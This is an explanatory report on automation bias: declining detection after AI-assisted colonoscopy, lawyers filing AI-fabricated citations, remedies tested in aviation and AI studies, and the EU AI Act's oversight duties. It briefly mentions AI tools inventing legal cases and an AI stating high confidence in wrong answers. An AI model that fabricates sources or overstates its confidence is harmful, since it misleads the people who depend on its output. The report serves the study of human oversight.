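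Particle News' *AI Use in Colonoscopies Linked to Decline in Clinician Detection Skills* reports that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI. That is 2.9 points higher than without AI in the same period, but 3.1 points lower than before it was introduced. If the doctors had only come to depend on the AI, using it should have made up for most of the loss. The remaining gap could mean that they had become worse at the parts of the job AI can't do, such as bringing every fold of the bowel into view, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

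Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Scientific American quotes the researchers as saying that AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which are problems of attention and effort. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth may search less actively when it is off, yet recognise the growth at once if someone points to it. This could be a habit left over from working with AI, but it doesn't meet Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency, because no automated system is running.

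Researchers could ask the same doctors to identify growths in short clips of recorded colonoscopies before and after months of AI use. Doctors who did worse afterwards would have lost some ability to recognise growths. Those who did as well as before but spent less time searching during real procedures would need to change a habit, which might take less retraining. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that other studies still need to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy.

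Hospitals that use AI to read images could run a similar test with their own records. They would need to store what the AI marked and what the radiologist decided, then find out a year or two later which patients had cancer. The useful cases are the cancers that the AI failed to mark. If radiologists miss these more often than they miss cancers in similar images read without AI, the AI is probably making them search less. Counting how often radiologists agreed with the AI would not be enough, for the same reason that a 97% approval rate is not enough.

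### What incident records leave out

Aviation uses confidential incident reports and independent accident investigations to try to establish what the crew saw and did. Most AI users have no equivalent of either.

Courts can also reconstruct events in detail. In Ayinde, the judges had the lawyers' notes and internal emails, and in Flycatcher, Failla questioned the lawyer under oath. But anyone a court might punish has a reason to describe the lapse as favourably as possible. Courts also see only the false citations that reached a filing and that somebody caught.

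Most of this detail is lost when a case is entered in a database. Charlotin's list has columns for who used the AI, which tool it was, what it fabricated and what penalty followed, but none for what the person checked. To find out whether the lawyer opened the cited cases, a researcher has to read the decision, and many decisions do not include that information.

The AI Incident Database covers a wider range of harms, and one of its 2026 entries involves human review directly. OpenAI's system reportedly flagged a user's violent chats, and the company reviewed them and banned the account. It allegedly did not alert the police before the user was identified as the suspect in a school shooting in British Columbia. The entry includes a date, a summary and the number of reports, and the database also names developers and deployers. According to the summary, OpenAI did not consider the threat credible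 and imminent, but the summary does not include which messages the reviewers saw or how long they spent on them. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers missed something or judged it differently from how it looks now.

Companies could record much of the missing evidence. A coding tool that logs approvals could also log how long each request was on the screen and whether the user opened the file it would change. These logs would work somewhat like a flight recorder, though they would not show what the user understood. A confidential reporting system would add near misses that never reach a court or newspaper, such as a lawyer finding an invented case an hour before the deadline.

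## What reduces complacency, and what rules now ask for

An employer could use logs and near-miss reports to find where people fail to check, but would still have to decide what to do about it. Researchers have tested many remedies, first on aviation tasks and more recently with AI aids. Most have drawbacks, and a remedy that makes people doubt bad advice may also make them doubt good advice.

### Instructions, reminders and practice

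Telling people to check is the easiest remedy, but on its own it achieves little. In Skitka's study of students working alone or in pairs, ordering them to verify every instruction made no significant difference, and explaining the errors to them reduced only commission errors.

Skitka also tested a reminder in that study. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction, right or wrong, so it didn't indicate which ones to check. They made about as many errors as participants who didn't see it.

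An explanation may work better for wrong instructions than for missed events because each instruction can remind people of what they learned. They get no such reminder when the aid fails to announce an event, and 51% of participants missed at least one of these unannounced events.

More practice with the automation does not seem to help much either. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training before they supervised automation in a flight simulation. High, constant reliability still increased complacency, and the researchers mention no benefit from the longer training in their summary of the results. An extra half-hour with automation that nearly always works may improve people's skill, but it also gives them more experience of checking and finding nothing wrong. Training in which the automation visibly fails is more promising, as the Berlin experiments showed.

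### Answering for the result

If people check less because they feel less responsible, making them answer for their work should help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 181 non-pilots. Participants made fewer errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those accountable for other aspects of the task did not improve in the same way.

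So it matters what people are held accountable for. Someone who must justify slow responses has a reason to accept advice quickly. But the experiment doesn't show that a feeling of responsibility caused the improvement. People who expect questions about their accuracy may try harder, as they might for a cash prize. The participants who received money and feedback rejected more of an AI's faulty answers, even though they were accountable to nobody.

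Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only by looking back through the data. Conscientious pilots would probably both report feeling accountable and check more, so the feeling may not have caused the checking.

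Airline pilots already answer for their flights to their employer and to the authority that licenses them, so making them accountable to a researcher as well may add little. Lawyers also answer to the court for what they file and risk fines for false citations, yet some still file them. Accountability probably helps most when people have had little of it, as with reviewers whose approvals nobody examines.

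### A second pair of eyes

In Skitka's study, 48 pairs did no better than 48 people working alone. Participants followed about 54% of the wrong instructions on average, or 3.25 out of six. If two people checked independently and either could stop a mistake, a pair would follow only about 29%, or 1.8 out of six. A study of this size would almost certainly have detected such a large improvement, but it could have missed a benefit of less than one instruction in six.

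*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports the same result for events that the aid failed to announce, so the second person was not working as an independent check. One reason may be that these co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to speak up in time.

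Professional crews might do better, because they train to challenge each other. NASA ran a companion simulation with airline pilots, but it tested only two-person crews, so it can't show whether crews outperformed pilots working alone. In the SAS crew at New York, neither pilot made the standard callouts for excess speed. This is only one flight, but it shows that a procedure doesn't guarantee the second pilot will intervene.

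An employer can also use a machine as the second checker. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, described how devices installed as backups became the main source of warning after a period of dependable service. He cited two accidents in the United States, involving a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas. Both crews apparently did not check before takeoff that the aircraft was correctly set up, as they should have, and the warning systems that should have alerted them failed.

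The backup can still be worth having despite such accidents. Suppose crews without a warning system forget this check on one flight in 1,000, and the warning fails one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both occur on one flight in a million. If crews come to rely on the warning and forget ten times as often, both occur on one flight in 100,000. The accident rate is then ten times higher than if crews had stayed as careful as before, but still 100 times lower than without the warning.

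However, the calculation holds only if the failures are independent. A power failure that disables the warning might also distract the crew. An AI that reviews code may miss the same defects as the AI that wrote it. In that case, a programmer who relies on the review loses more than the calculation suggests.

### Giving the work back for a while

People monitor automation better after they have done the task themselves for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy showed this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), using the joystick, fuel and engine gauge tasks. Partway through the session, some participants took over the engine gauges from the automation for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than people who had supervised it throughout.

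The drawback is that people work without the automation's help during those ten minutes. If the automation catches 87.5% of faults and a person supervising it catches a third of the rest, together they catch about 92%. Suppose that people work by hand for ten minutes of every hour, catching 75% of faults, and that this raises their share of the automation's misses from a third to 55% for the other 50 minutes. Over the whole hour, they catch about 91%. (Apart from the automation's reliability and the one-third figure, these numbers are invented.) So the remedy can improve monitoring without improving the overall result. It is more attractive if the benefit lasts for hours, or if people can do the manual work when little is at stake.

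A computer could also choose when to switch a task between manual and automatic control. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, recorded electrical activity from 40 students' scalps and calculated a measure of engagement every two seconds. For half of them, changes in this measure triggered the switches in the joystick task. Each of the others received the same sequence of switches as one of these students, regardless of their own brain activity. The two groups performed about equally well, although students with high complacency potential had better situation awareness when their own brain activity controlled the switching.

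In a second experiment, students could press a button for ten seconds of automatic control. They did worse on the fuel task and reported a higher workload than partners whose controls switched at the same times without their choosing, apparently because deciding when to use the automation was an extra task. Neither experiment contradicts the 1996 result, because students took over only the joystick task, never the gauges whose automation they were supposed to monitor.

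### Showing when the aid is likely to be wrong

A person who knows only that an aid is right 90% of the time can't tell which pieces of advice to check. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a remedy with 30 instructor pilots in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006). Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid for handling ice. All of them knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw its confidence level from moment to moment.

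Pilots with the changing confidence display had fewer stalls caused by ice, judged the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. Unlike the word "Verify", the display showed them when checking was most worthwhile. In the trial with ChatGPT-5.1, physicians scored higher with warning cues, which suggests that people can also use cues about AI advice.

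A confidence display's usefulness depends on the accuracy of its figures. If an AI reports 95% confidence in most of its wrong answers, the display will direct attention away from them. People may also neglect cases marked as safe, much as mammogram readers may neglect unmarked films. A hospital would need to test the display on its own patients, because an AI's confidence may match its accuracy in one population and not in another.

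### Showing the evidence, or only part of the advice

Designers can make errors easier to notice by showing people the data behind a recommendation. The altitude display, for example, helped air traffic controllers reject bad advice. It greatly reduced the harm the first time the advice was wrong and slightly improved routine performance. Wickens presents it as a possible "free lunch". Automating less of the work would also soften the effect of a failure, but people would lose some of the benefit when the automation was right.

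Any extra display takes up space and a little attention, and designers elsewhere may not find a gap in information as obvious as the controllers' poor view of altitude. Still, the evidence favours displaying raw data over adding a second automated system, which can repeat the first one's mistake.

Another approach is for the aid to give people information and let them choose what to do. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information in the icing study, but not in the Berlin one. Without a recommendation, people also have to work out a response themselves, even when the aid would have given them the right one.

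An AI can instead withhold part of its answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw a solution without an explanation. Showing the complete solution worked better still, perhaps because people could check every step and find the mistake.

### When explanations help

*AI Watchdog* cites evidence that an AI's explanations can make people more likely to accept its incorrect recommendations. It also summarises five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

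*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) explains such results by suggesting that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, much like the calculation of how often to check a machine. Suppose a problem takes ten minutes to solve. If an explanation lets a person check the answer in one minute, checking is worthwhile. If the explanation takes twelve minutes to follow, a person who wants to be sure should solve the problem without it, and a person in a hurry will probably accept the answer.

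This helps explain why citations are a weak safeguard in medicine and law. A citation lets people check a claim, but checking is often slow. Quoting the relevant passage, with a link to its place in the source, would make checking faster. People would still need a way to confirm that the passage was genuine and that the AI had not left out an important qualification.

### Making people think first

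Some designers deliberately make it harder to accept advice quickly, to push people to reason for themselves. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people using an AI aid. One made people decide before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. On average, people followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations. The designs helped people who enjoyed effortful thinking more than those who didn't, though the second group probably needed more help.

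The designs had two drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports that the designs also made people rely less on correct advice.

When an aid is good, the harm from overriding more of its right answers can outweigh the benefit of catching more of its errors. The physicians who used CORA corrected 31 of its 92 errors and overrode 67 of its 644 right answers. If a forced delay led them to correct 46 errors but override 97 right answers, they would gain 15 right answers and lose 30, and their accuracy would fall from 82.6% to 80.6%. A study that tested them only on CORA's errors would make the delay look like a success.

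Forcing people to think does not always help, even when the advice is bad. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 participants received AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three designs meant to force participants to think failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who disliked effortful thinking. Violence is hard for anyone to predict, so people who stop to think may have no better answer of their own, though the experiment did not establish this explanation.

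Time is a further obstacle. A doctor who must record an opinion before seeing the AI's may do so carefully for the first patient but carelessly by the thirtieth. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on ways to reduce bias from AI advice, describes another risk, which comes from offering users choices to keep them involved. In an earlier experiment, people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow its advice, whether or not it was accurate.

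### Planting errors during normal work

Employers could extend the training that worked in Berlin by occasionally planting a wrong diagnosis or a missed fault in everyday work, then telling people whether they caught it. If an aid makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, planting ten more doubles the number its users encounter. Users also get quick feedback, which a hospital's records might not provide for years.

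The evidence for this is indirect. The Berlin researchers tested training with failures over a single session. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its coding agent to measure how often people caught them, but did not test whether planting them makes people more careful. Someone would also have to stop each planted error before it did harm. People might learn to recognise the planted errors and relax about everything else. The Berlin results also suggest that planting wrong diagnoses would do little to make people look for faults the aid had missed.

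### What aviation asks of pilots

American aviation rules rely mainly on procedures and practice. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, argued that crew monitoring can be the last line of defence against an error. They worked for NASA, US Airways and the main American pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now calls the pilot who is not flying the "pilot monitoring", and federal regulations require that pilot to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual.

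The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) advises airlines on how to define monitoring duties and train pilots in them. The agency's later *Flightpath Management* (2022) covers monitoring together with manual flying and the use of automation. Both are advisory circulars, which recommend methods but do not by themselves create legal requirements.

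Specifying who monitors the flight path addresses a weakness, since the captain of Eastern 401 left nobody watching it. But the experiments suggest that assigning the job is not enough if that person has other work, as Skitka's co-pilots did. The most useful procedures are therefore probably those that move paperwork and programming away from times when the aircraft is climbing, descending or turning. The drawback is that crews must start these jobs earlier or leave them until later.

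In a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, the FAA also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Its main concern was loss of flying skill, and practice is an obvious remedy. The evidence that hand flying improves monitoring is weaker. Participants in the 1996 experiment controlled by hand the same gauges they later supervised. Hand flying requires pilots to watch airspeed and altitude, and that habit may carry over to flights with the autopilot on, but it gives them no practice at reading the mode display.

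### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias directly. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The category includes some systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate, to do the following:

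| What overseers must be able to do | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Pilots used an icing aid better when they knew its confidence in each case, not just its overall reliability. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | An explanation of the errors reduced wrong instructions followed, but not missed events. |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking easier than doing the task. |
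| Disregard or override the output | Participants in most experiments were free to do this and often did not. |
| Intervene or stop the system | This helps only if they notice the problem in time, which the crew of Eastern 401 did not. |

The duty about automation bias refers to a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for a decision. That emphasis fits the evidence fairly well, but Skitka's students who had learned about both kinds of error still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training.

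Awareness is therefore a reasonable minimum but a weak main safeguard. It helps least when an AI misses something, such as a cancer it fails to mark. The wording leaves providers so much freedom that one might add a paragraph to the manual while another builds a tested confidence display, which would have much better evidence behind it. A regulator could tell them apart by asking for an experiment in which typical users receive both correct and incorrect output, since a test with only incorrect output would reward a system that made people reject everything.

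Under Article 26, employers and other organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In practice, that support includes time. A trained reviewer whose caseload doubles may check each case less, as the programmers did when their company doubled its output.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most of the uses listed in the Act, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July delayed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

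When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical characteristic, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Skitka's pairs shared a screen and a single set of buttons, so their results don't necessarily count against the separate checks the Act requires.

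Two reviewers who check matches separately can still make the same mistakes. If each accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. But if the close lookalikes that fool one reviewer also fool the other, nearly 20% will. Each may also look less carefully because the other will check. An agency could test whether reviewers make the same mistakes by giving them some known false matches and comparing how often each person accepts one with how often both accept the same one.
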